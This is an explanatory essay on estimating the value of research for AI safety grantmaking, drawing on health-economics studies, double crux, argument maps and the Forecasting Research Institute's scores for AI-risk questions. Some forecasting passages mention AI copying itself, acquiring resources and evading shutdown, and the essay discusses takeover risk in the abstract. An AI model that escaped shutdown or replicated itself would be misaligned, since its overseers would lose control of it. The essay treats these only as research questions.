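In *How to estimate the health benefits of additional research*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2015) estimated the value of further trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Early in a long series of trials, there was a 69 per cent chance that the drug reduced deaths. If British hospitals had adopted it then, the 31 per cent chance of being wrong would have meant losing an average of 6,264 lives a year, which is the most that further research could have saved. Some trials later, the chance of being wrong had fallen to 9 per cent, and the most that further research could save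 had fallen to 306 lives a year. Later still, that maximum was 27 lives a year.

As the chance of error fell from 31 to 9 per cent, the value of further research fell by 95 per cent. The new evidence had nearly ruled out that the drug was very harmful, so if using it was a mistake, it was probably a small one. By then the drug was already expected to save thousands of lives a year, but neither the latest trial nor the combined evidence had reached statistical significance. Waiting for significance could have led to far more deaths than further trials were likely to prevent.

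Research can also be well worth its price. The CRASH trial tested steroids for head injuries when uncertainty about them was leading to an expected 40 deaths a year. McKenna, Griffin and colleagues calculated in *Methods to place a value on additional evidence* (2016) that Britain's health service would have had to spend another £205 million elsewhere to do as much good as the trial.

Health agencies have adopted parts of the method. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's account of the impact of its own research, reports that the body advising the English health service on new treatments has recommended such calculations since 2008. An American institute has used the same principles to help decide how to spend $3.8 billion on research.

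Jackson, Baio, Heath and colleagues (2022) note in *Value of information analysis in models to inform health policy* that the ideas are general enough for other fields. Health economists start with better numbers, though, because they can count deaths in trials and estimate how many patients will face the choice. The method needs a probability for every important uncertainty, and an AI safety funder would have to guess most of these probabilities, as well as how much good each grant would do. The funder can still estimate whether an answer is worth nothing, about 1 per cent of its budget or about 20 per cent, and that is often enough to decide whether to look for one.

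### Disagreement and uncertainty

The value of settling a disagreement can differ from the value of learning the truth. Two advisers who put the probability of H at 0.6 and 0.9 both recommend grant A. A funder who found out which of them had weighed the evidence better would still choose A, so that discovery would be worth nothing. But if H is false, both advisers are recommending the wrong grant, so learning whether H is true is worth 1.2 units to the adviser at 0.6 and 0.3 to the one at 0.9.

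The table below takes the position of a funder who trusts two advisers equally and so holds the average of their credences.

| Advisers' credences | Funder's credence | Value of learning whose credence is better | Value of learning whether H is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

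The funder's two advisers put the probability of H at 0.42 and 0.44 and recommend different grants. Settling their disagreement is worth almost nothing to the funder, but learning whether H is true is worth nearly a quarter of the budget. Learning this would be worth just as much if both advisers had said 0.43.

In the last row, one adviser is certain that H is true and the other is certain that it is false. Each values the answer at zero, because each expects it to confirm the grant they already recommend, so both would advise against paying for a study. But the funder, who thinks each is equally likely to be right, should be willing to give up as much as $20 million of a $100 million budget for the answer. Confident experts are worth asking about H, but they may be bad judges of whether it needs more research.

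Carla and Dev, the grantmakers who put a political campaign's chance of success at 57 and 53 per cent, would also do better to study the campaign than to debate their estimates. For someone halfway between them, finding out whose estimate is better is worth 0.2 units. Finding out whether the campaign would work is worth 4.95 units, because that person could then gain the 10 units of good without risking 10 units of harm. Even a small trial campaign that gave only weak evidence might be worth more than agreeing on an estimate.

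### What an answer costs

Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of collecting data from the data's value and recommend the sample size that leaves the largest difference. A funder should also subtract the good lost by waiting, because money held back for a study does no good in the meantime and some grants do less good if they are made later.

The loss from delay can be weighed against the value of a study in the same way as the study's cost. At a credence of 0.5, the 80 per cent study raises the value of the foundation's money from 6 to 6.8 units, so the study is worth waiting for only if the delay destroys less than 11.8 per cent of the 6.8. If the study costs $5 million and the delay also makes every remaining dollar 8 per cent less useful, the foundation ends up with 6.8 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 5.9 units. That is slightly less than the 6 it would get by funding A at once, although either loss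 alone would have left it with more than 6.

Staff time can cost more than the salary paid for it. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move $30 million a year, so one who spends a month investigating H delays about $2.5 million of grants. If the delay lasts a year and reduces the value of those grants by 10 per cent, the month costs the equivalent of $250,000. Some of the grants may also never be made, because a founder who hears nothing may take another job.

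Estimating what an answer is worth takes time, so it makes sense to start with the value of perfect information. If knowing the whole truth about H would be worth less than the proposed study costs, no further calculation is needed. For health research, *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) provides a spreadsheet that requires only three assessments: how uncertain the measured outcomes are, how that uncertainty affects a programme's benefits and costs, and what health care the programme's cost would displace.

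### What the calculation can miss

The value of an answer depends on which options someone has listed. *The Importance of Being Unsure* points out that a message with no value for one set of actions can be valuable for another. Suppose the foundation could also fund the invention of new training methods, which would do 14 units of good if H is false and none if it is true. At a credence of 0.9 in H, that grant is worth only 1.4, so nobody would think to list it. But it would be the best grant if the foundation learned that H was false, so including it raises the value of perfect information from 0.3 to 1.2.

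A funder can avoid some of this error by asking what it would want to do after each possible answer, before it decides what the answer is worth. That doesn't help with options that only the research would reveal. Exploratory research is often valuable because it reveals such options, so a calculated value of zero isn't a good argument against it. Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2013), in *Expected health benefits of additional evidence*, accept that no such analysis can include everything that matters, and defend theirs as a useful starting point for discussion.

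Another objection is that an answer that doesn't affect this grant may affect later ones. *The distinction between inference and decision* (Lindley, 1977) argues that the updated probabilities are all that any decision needs from the data, so one study of H can serve every later choice that depends on H. The foundation should therefore count those later choices. If it will choose between A and B every year for five years, with $100 million each time, the ceiling of 20 per cent applies to $500 million. It should count fewer years if the answer would soon go out of date or become obvious anyway.

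Acting now can also make it harder to learn later. In 2001 the English health service approved a class of Alzheimer's drugs whose long-term effects were still very uncertain. Claxton and colleagues report that a large public trial then couldn't recruit enough patients, because the drugs had become widely available. The best option on current evidence may therefore be worth delaying if adopting it would end the research. A funder that pays to train every promising applicant has a similar problem, because it has no comparable untrained group to judge the training against.

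Some research is meant to change other people's minds. A statistician "has to convince not only herself, but other investigators", as *The analogy between decision and inference* puts it. Suppose a second foundation, also with $100 million, has a credence of 0.3 in H and funds B. The first foundation's credence is 0.9, so the 80 per cent study has no value for its own choice. But the first foundation sees a 74 per cent chance that the study will favour H, which would lead the second foundation to switch to A. By the first foundation's estimates, the chance of that switch is worth 2.8 units, nine times what it could gain by learning whether H is true and using the answer only for its own choice.

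This value is real, but a study may be an expensive way to get it. Claxton and colleagues' 2013 paper separates the value of new evidence from the value of getting people to act on existing evidence. In the streptokinase case, when more research could have saved at most 306 lives a year, wider use of the drug would have saved about 6,100. The first foundation should start by showing the second why it is at 0.9. If it still wants the study, it should treat the second foundation as the decision-maker and check that an 80 per cent study would change that foundation's decision. Research aimed at people who demand much stronger evidence before they change course takes longer and is less likely to change what they do.

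The hardest objection to answer is that an established funder can use the method to dismiss its critics, by saying that no plausible result would change its grants. The calculation doesn't inherently favour the status quo, because it makes no difference which option is current practice, but it does use the funder's own credence. For a funder that prefers A, a perfect answer is worth 3 × (1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the funder's confidence grows, whether or not it has good reasons for that confidence. The more overconfident a funder is, the more it will underestimate the value of checking its views.

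A partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with the critics' numbers and publish the switching point. Critics of a foundation with a credence of 90 per cent would then know that they don't have to argue it down to 43 per cent. Once its credence falls below 75 per cent, the 80 per cent study becomes worth something to it. If they can't lower its credence that far, they could propose a study accurate enough to change its mind at 90 per cent.

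## Finding the questions on which a disagreement turns

The foundation in the earlier examples already knew it should study whether today's training methods will keep working on much stronger AI systems. People in a real dispute often don't know which question divides them, so they argue about points that wouldn't change anyone's mind.

### Double crux

Double crux is a way for two people to look for that question together. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning at workshops. The two people start with a claim A that they disagree about, then look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The person who believes A would give it up if they learned that B was false, and the other would accept A if they learned that B was true.

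Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether schools should have uniforms. Both might accept that schools should have them if they prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. Sabien counts this as success even before anyone has looked at evidence on bullying, because the two now agree about what the choice depends on.

Suppose two grantmakers, Elena and Farid, have $2 million to give. Elena wants to pay for additional independent evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Farid wants to pay for more training courses in AI safety.

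Elena and Farid first make their disagreement concrete, because "evaluation matters more than education" is too vague to settle. CFAR recommends asking about actions and specific sums, such as how to spend the next $10,000, so they ask whether evaluation or education should get the $2 million this year.

Next, Elena and Farid each write down what would change their mind, working separately so that neither reacts to the other's list. Elena would fund the courses if AI companies ignored outside tests, or if evaluation groups couldn't find qualified people to hire. Farid would fund the evaluators if most people on the courses would have entered the field anyway, or if evaluation groups had qualified applicants they couldn't afford to hire.

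When Elena and Farid compare lists, they find hiring on both. Elena thinks the evaluation groups are short of money, and Farid thinks they are short of qualified people. So B could be the claim that the groups turned away at least ten qualified applicants last year for lack of money.

CFAR would have the two grantmakers imagine getting the answer before they look for evidence. Farid imagines learning that the groups turned away ten good people, and notices that he would still hesitate, because those people may since have taken other safety jobs. The grantmakers therefore change B to say that the groups could fill ten new posts with qualified people within six months. They can then ask the groups which people applied in their last hiring round and which of them would still accept a job.

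Suppose that funding evaluators does 8 units of good if B is true and 2 if it is false, while funding courses does 4 units if B is true and 6 if it is false. Evaluators are then the better grant if the probability of B is above 50 per cent, and courses are better if it is below. Elena puts the probability at 70 per cent and Farid puts it at 30, so they choose different grants. Each would expect to gain 1.2 units from learning whether B is true, so a perfect answer is worth more than $300,000 of the $2 million to either of them. A few phone calls won't give them a perfect answer, but would cost almost nothing.

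If Elena and Farid had started with the chance of an AI catastrophe instead, they might have found a good double crux that had no bearing on their grant. CFAR's instructions count two people as disagreeing when one is 60 per cent sure of a claim and the other is 90 per cent sure. In the earlier example, two advisers with those credences both recommended grant A. The method is therefore most useful to a funder when the claim the two people start with is about what to fund.

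Sabien writes that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", so its popularity at workshops is weak evidence that it works. It may help mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. A reader of the chapter also complains that the technique directs people to search their own beliefs when they should be learning about the world. The reader compares some users to people who know no medicine and debate whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without opening a textbook. Elena and Farid would make the same mistake if they debated the job market all afternoon and never called anyone who hires evaluators.

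### Maps of an argument

A dispute among many people can involve dozens of linked questions, which are hard to keep track of in conversation. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps such a dispute. The map's boxes contain 15 hypotheses, written as questions, along with problems, scenarios and approaches to research. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from a hypothesis to the ideas that each answer supports. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows show "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical proof.

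One box is about whether today's machine learning can reach human-level ability across nearly all economically useful mental work. This is close to the foundation's question about training methods. Cottier and Shah note that someone who isn't confident that it can may prefer foundational research, which seeks a deeper understanding of intelligence, to research on current systems.

The map connects beliefs to kinds of research, but it contains no budgets or probabilities and isn't addressed to any particular decision-maker. One of its makers told a commenter that it was "not even designed to guide what people should work on", though it could serve that purpose. The same commenter had noticed that AI timelines were missing, which matters because someone who expects powerful AI soon may think there is no time for foundational research. In October 2021, another reader asked whether the map was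 still relevant to anyone's active plans.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a later team's much larger map, which is built in software, can take probability estimates, and is meant to help with planning and decisions. Its nodes include safety research programmes as well as uncertain claims and quantities, such as how fast computer hardware will improve. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. The map ends in several kinds of catastrophe. The team planned to enter experts' probabilities, run the model many times with random draws from them, and count how often each catastrophe happened.

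Getting those probabilities proved hard. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team explained that experts might give different answers simply because they understood the terms differently. So it designed a preliminary exercise in which experts sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. When the team wrote the post, it had tried this only on its own members. It was also unsure whether the numbers would be informative, and thought the map itself might be more valuable.

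The published accounts of the two maps don't mention any grant that changed because of either map. The MTAIR team hoped to inform decision-makers in the effective altruism movement, and it received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for its own work. *Appendix K*, the roadmap for a later project to build such maps automatically, still describes funding decisions based on formal models as part of an imagined future.

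The main difficulty is that people disagree about which factors on the map affect which others, as well as about the probabilities. Better software won't remove this disagreement, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists as a key challenge for the field. If one expert thinks slow AI progress would make alignment easier and another thinks it would make no difference, their maps will differ even if they agree on how likely slow progress is.

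### Which kinds of claims divide people

Drawing these maps by hand takes a lot of work, so *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses language models to find where arguments about AI risk diverge. Its current figures cover the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. Two AI models separately summarised each guest's views on AI risk and broke them into conclusions and supporting claims. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one, giving 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

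For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They used the models to find claims on which the two arguments conflicted, and then to judge whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled a different one. If it wouldn't, it counted as a root disagreement.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
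|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

*Figures for existential risk, from Truong and colleagues. The remainder are definitions.*

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Only a fifth are about facts, even though speakers state facts more often than anything else. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger is manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible. The models found three root disagreements between the two men. One is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depend on it. Another is a causal question about whether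 many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether past success with countermeasures is any guide to failures that nobody can undo.

The result for causes and forecasts looks fairly robust. An earlier version of the paper, which used older models and fewer episodes, put their combined share at 64 per cent. Truong and colleagues also say that an adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion after months of direct discussion (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*). The share for values is much less certain, because it rose from about 1 per cent in the earlier version to 11 per cent in the current one.

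Podcast guests may also leave out their real reasons, and Truong and colleagues say they analyse only the reasoning people express. When two doctoral students checked 109 of the arguments the models had extracted by November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of them.

These findings suggest that a funder who wants to settle disputes about AI risk should prioritize forecasts and tests of causal claims over collecting facts that both sides already accept. The findings don't show which disputes are worth settling.

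### From a map of beliefs to a map of decisions

Engineers sometimes study accidents with a fault tree. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains, they put an event such as damage to a reactor core at the top and trace the combinations of failures that could lead to it. A funder can draw a similar tree with a choice at the top. The next level contains the questions that affect how much good each option would do, and the level below that contains the questions that would help answer them. The funder then removes every branch that can't change the choice.

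With two options, only the difference in value between them matters. If θ is everything the funder is unsure about, that difference is

D(θ) = U(first option, θ) − U(second option, θ)

A question stays on the map if at least one possible answer would change whether the average of D is above or below zero. For Elena and Farid, D is the value of funding evaluators minus the value of funding courses. D is 4 if the groups can fill the new posts and −4 if they can't, so the question of whether they can fill them stays on the map.

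They also keep the other questions on their lists. If companies ignored outside tests and this halved the good that evaluators do, D would be 0 or −5, and Elena would switch to courses. If most students would have entered the field anyway and this halved the good that courses do, D would be 6 or −1, and Farid would switch to evaluators. But if AI were twice as dangerous as they thought, both grants would do twice as much good and neither choice would change, so they can remove the branch about how dangerous AI is and everything below it.

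| Question | Elena switches if the answer is | Farid switches if the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Could the groups fill ten new posts? | No | Yes |
| Do AI companies act on outside tests? | No | Neither |
| Would the students have entered the field anyway? | Neither | Yes |
| Is AI twice as dangerous as they thought? | Neither | Neither |

None of the three remaining questions is among Cottier and Shah's 15 hypotheses. Their map covers how AI will develop and how it might fail, whereas this grant depends on job applicants, company behaviour and the effect of courses. A funder who started from the map and only removed hypotheses from it would not have found these questions, so it helps to start from the options and work down to the questions.

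In an online forum exchange about an international halt to AI development, participants identified the questions on which their disagreement depended. One participant supports a treaty that would stop development, possibly for decades. Another supports controlled development, in which countries would agree to build AI only up to the strongest systems they could confidently control, and would use those systems for safety research.

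The halt supporter agrees that pausing for 30 years and then developing AI very quickly would be bad, but denies that this counts against a halt, because if governments could choose how fast to go, they could also go slowly after the pause. The supporter of controlled development still thinks the possibility of rushing after a pause has some relevance.

Whether the point about pace favours either plan depends on how long the treaty would last. If it held, governments could choose a slow pace later, so the point would favour neither plan, but if it collapsed after 20 years, they might lose that option. The question of whether the treaty would last should therefore come before the question about pace. The supporter of controlled development calls the treaty's durability the main question, and mentions war games in which such agreements often broke down.

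The two also agree to drop some questions, such as whether an AI takeover might leave people alive. A third participant explains that if the plans differ only in how much they reduce the chance of a takeover, how bad a takeover would be can't affect which plan is better. The question would matter again if one plan reduced that chance but made something else worse, such as the risk of a single country dominating the world.

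They don't treat political difficulty as decisive either. The halt supporter thinks both plans would begin by seeking as much national and international cooperation as possible, and that a halt would need only two or three further steps. If that is right, a foundation choosing this year's diplomacy grants could fund the same work under either plan, so the dispute wouldn't affect its choice. The dispute could still matter to a foundation deciding whether to fund research on controlling strong AI systems, because controlled development relies on that research much more than a halt does.

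### Where these methods break down

Sometimes the two sides have no crux in common. If the evaluation groups refused to discuss their applicants, each remaining question could change only Elena's mind or only Farid's. They could still study whether companies act on outside tests. If companies ignore the tests, Elena would join Farid in favoring courses, but if companies act on them, the disagreement would remain. The study might still be worth its cost, as long as nobody expected it to settle the disagreement whatever it found.

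People can also have many reasons and no single crux. CFAR describes someone with eight beliefs supporting a conclusion, any five of which would be enough. An opponent would have to overturn four of them to change the conclusion. A funder who tested each belief separately would decide that none was worth studying, even though investigating all eight might change the decision. A funder should therefore check whether several branches could together change the choice before removing them from a map.

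A stated crux may not be the real one. Sabien describes people who bury their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, perhaps without realising it, and an opponent then wastes time on the others. He also accepts that two people may check a crux and find that one of them hasn't changed their mind. In the exchange about a halt, the supporter suspected that the chance of people surviving a takeover mattered more to an opponent than the opponent believed. The opponent replied that this chance wasn't a crux, but that some of the views behind their estimate of it might be, because those views also implied that a takeover would be easier to avoid.

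Funders can guard against this by writing down, before they see any evidence, which grant they would make given each possible answer. If Farid learns that the groups can fill their posts and still wants to fund courses, he and Elena will know he has another reason and can start looking for it.

Progress is harder when the sides disagree about what counts as evidence. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, a forum post based on its author's impressions of the literature, suggests several such differences. Some people find a careful chain of reasoning about future AI persuasive, while others want experiments or proofs. Some trust detailed arguments about AI itself, while others prefer to compare it with earlier technologies. People also disagree about how far to defer to experts.

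Such people can use double crux to find the source of their disagreement and still have no way to resolve it. The MTAIR team planned to add the reliability of long-term forecasting to its model as a separate uncertainty, which would lower confidence in all the results. But people who disagree about that reliability would enter different numbers for it. It may be more practical to agree in advance on what evidence would count. Elena might accept an argument that companies have good commercial reasons to act on outside tests, while Farid might want three cases in which a company delayed a release because of such a test. If they can't agree on a standard, they should find that out before they pay for a study.

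The post also lists tolerance for risk, which can leave people divided even when they agree about all the evidence. Carla and Dev might both come to think their political campaign has a 60 per cent chance of working. Its expected value would then be 2 units, compared with 1 for the audits. Dev could still choose the audits because he isn't willing to accept a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm.

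## Scoring forecasting questions by how much they would change minds

Double crux sessions and argument maps can produce more questions than anyone has time to investigate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions useful to decision-makers, has tried to rank questions about AI risk by how much their answers would change people's minds.

FRI uses two scores. The first measures how far people expect the answer to a question to move their own estimate. FRI calls this "value of information", but *belief-based information score* is a clearer name because, unlike the decision value of information, the score doesn't account for whether anyone would act differently. The second, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

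### How far an answer would move one person

The information score connects two events. U is the event people ultimately care about, such as a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and c is an earlier event that might change their estimate of U. The score is

[P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))] / H(U)

P(U) is the person's current probability for U, while P(c) and P(not c) are their probabilities that c will and won't happen. P(U|c) is the probability they would give U if c happened, and P(U|not c) is the probability they would give it if c didn't. KL(x, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured the loss from splitting a budget according to the wrong credence. Here it measures the size of a change of mind from y to x:

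KL(x, y) = x × log(x/y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

H(U) is the person's current uncertainty about U, which information theorists call entropy:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Learning whether U will happen would remove all of a person's uncertainty about it, which is H(U). The score is therefore the share of that uncertainty that the person expects an answer to the question to remove. It runs from 0 for a question irrelevant to U to 100 per cent for one whose answer would settle whether U happens.

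*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. She gives a 35 per cent chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 per cent if that happened and fall to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. Using natural logarithms, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from her original estimate is 0.01835 in the first case and 0.00615 in the second. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is 0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104. The entropy of her original estimate is about 0.5, and dividing 0.0104 by this gives the question a score of about 2 per cent.

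A question about an alarming event can score much lower than this if the forecaster thinks the event is very unlikely. The sceptics in FRI's research said that two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030 would raise their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. But they put the chance of such disasters at about one in 400, so the question's median score was 0.01 per cent.

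To look for high-scoring questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for about an hour each for *Conditional Trees*. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10 per cent likely, that would raise this estimate a lot. Most did this for three successive dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions. They turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough to have a definite answer.

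Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers chose a shortlist from these forecasts and from rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Event | Where the question came from | Average score |
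|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI says it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Websites | 0.28% |
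| Before 2030, AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | Interviews | 0.02% |

*A selection from McCaslin and colleagues, as rated by seven or eight superforecasters.*

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 40. Among questions with later answers, those from the interviews scored eleven times as high, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

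The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The top question ranks first because of one strong opinion among seven raters, and the researchers had dropped it after the one-minute forecasts. The second question's rank also depends on one person, who thought the event only 0.5 per cent likely but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. That person's score was 25 per cent, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. Beating the popular questions is also a modest achievement because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about something else.

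Experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions and found those about later years far more informative. Questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9 per cent, against 0.63 per cent for questions about 2030. Their top question, at 14.7 per cent, was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and well-aligned AI system in 2070. An answer in 2070 would come too late to guide spending this decade.

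### How far an answer would bring two people together

To calculate the value of discrimination, FRI first measures how far apart two people are. If their probabilities for U are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

FRI adds the two terms because nobody knows who is right. The first is what the second person would gain in accuracy by adopting a if a were right, and the other is what the first person would gain by adopting b if b were right. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning whether c happened:

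D(a, b) − [P(c) × D(a₁, b₁) + P(not c) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here a₁ and b₁ are their probabilities for U if c happens, and a₀ and b₀ are their probabilities if it doesn't. P(c) is a compromise between their two forecasts of c. FRI multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts it back into a probability. They can expect to disagree less if the formula gives a positive value and more if it gives a negative one. Dividing that value by D(a, b) gives the change as a share of their current disagreement.

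FRI used this score in an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They debated on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

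The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Part of this small convergence came from outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously.

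Such projects, known as adversarial collaborations, often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34 per cent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said no one's had, and most of the others said it was complicated.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, and forecast 37 versions of the best ones. The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

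| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise between their forecasts of the test result is 22 per cent. D is 1.13 now, and would be 1.60 if the testers found the abilities and 0.92 if they didn't. The weighted average is 1.07, so Blake and Yael can expect the answer to remove about 5 per cent of their disagreement. In percentage points, their gap would shrink by about one, from 22.7 to 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, because they apply the 5 per cent, which comes from a logarithmic scale, directly to the gap in points.)

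Blake and Yael would move further apart if the testers found the abilities. They can expect to converge only because the testers probably won't find them, which would make Yael worry less. The result also depends on how hard the test is. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong complained that meeting one of the conditions would take a team of human engineers for models built to run on specialised hardware. If so, the answer could be "no" because the conditions were too strict, which wouldn't be a good reason for Yael to worry less.

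### Four explanations for the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested four explanations for why the two groups stayed so far apart. One was that they hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments or didn't understand them. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this, since both groups put in long hours and could summarise the other side's case. But a reader of FRI's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which came first in the concerned group's list of its own best arguments.

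The groups also often had different expectations for the years up to 2030, but those differences explained little of the dispute. No single question accounted for more than about 5 to 10 per cent of it. A combination of answers might explain more, because participants didn't say how they would react to several surprises at once.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier FRI tournament would put the risk at 5 per cent or more. These questions score well because a change of mind among trusted peers would probably reflect important new evidence. They don't help a funder much, because they don't indicate what that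 evidence might be or how to get it.

The question about alignment researchers would probably also widen the dispute. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30 per cent, would lower it to 15 per cent if the researchers halved theirs and raise it to about 34 per cent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was close to zero, wouldn't change hers. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so they could expect to disagree about 10 per cent more once they knew the answer.

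The evidence that the groups differ about the longer term was much stronger. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 per cent for the concerned group and 90 per cent for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts were much closer for severe outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

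The last explanation was that the groups' worldviews differ in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. A reader of the institute's post objected that the difference may not be that general, because nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, whatever their usual preferences.

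### What has happened since

Most of FRI's questions run until 2030, although a "yes" could come sooner. One was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. A panel of experts would judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces of the solution.

Both groups had thought this unlikely, with median forecasts of 10 per cent for the concerned group and 20 per cent for the sceptics. Yet the question had a median score of only 0.29 per cent for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20 per cent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 per cent if it didn't. So by the participants' own estimates, even such an achievement would barely affect their dispute.

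The sceptics came from FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk, and there are signs that its participants underestimated AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up in September 2025. It is a secondary source and gets some details of the tournament wrong, but it reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred, and that the experts had also underestimated progress.

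Such errors affect a question's score, because the score depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities for each event and the sceptics' own reactions to it. Before division by H(U), the median score for the METR question rose more than a hundredfold, and the question went from eighth place to second. If the sceptics are too confident that AI won't develop these abilities, they are also underestimating how much they could learn from a test.

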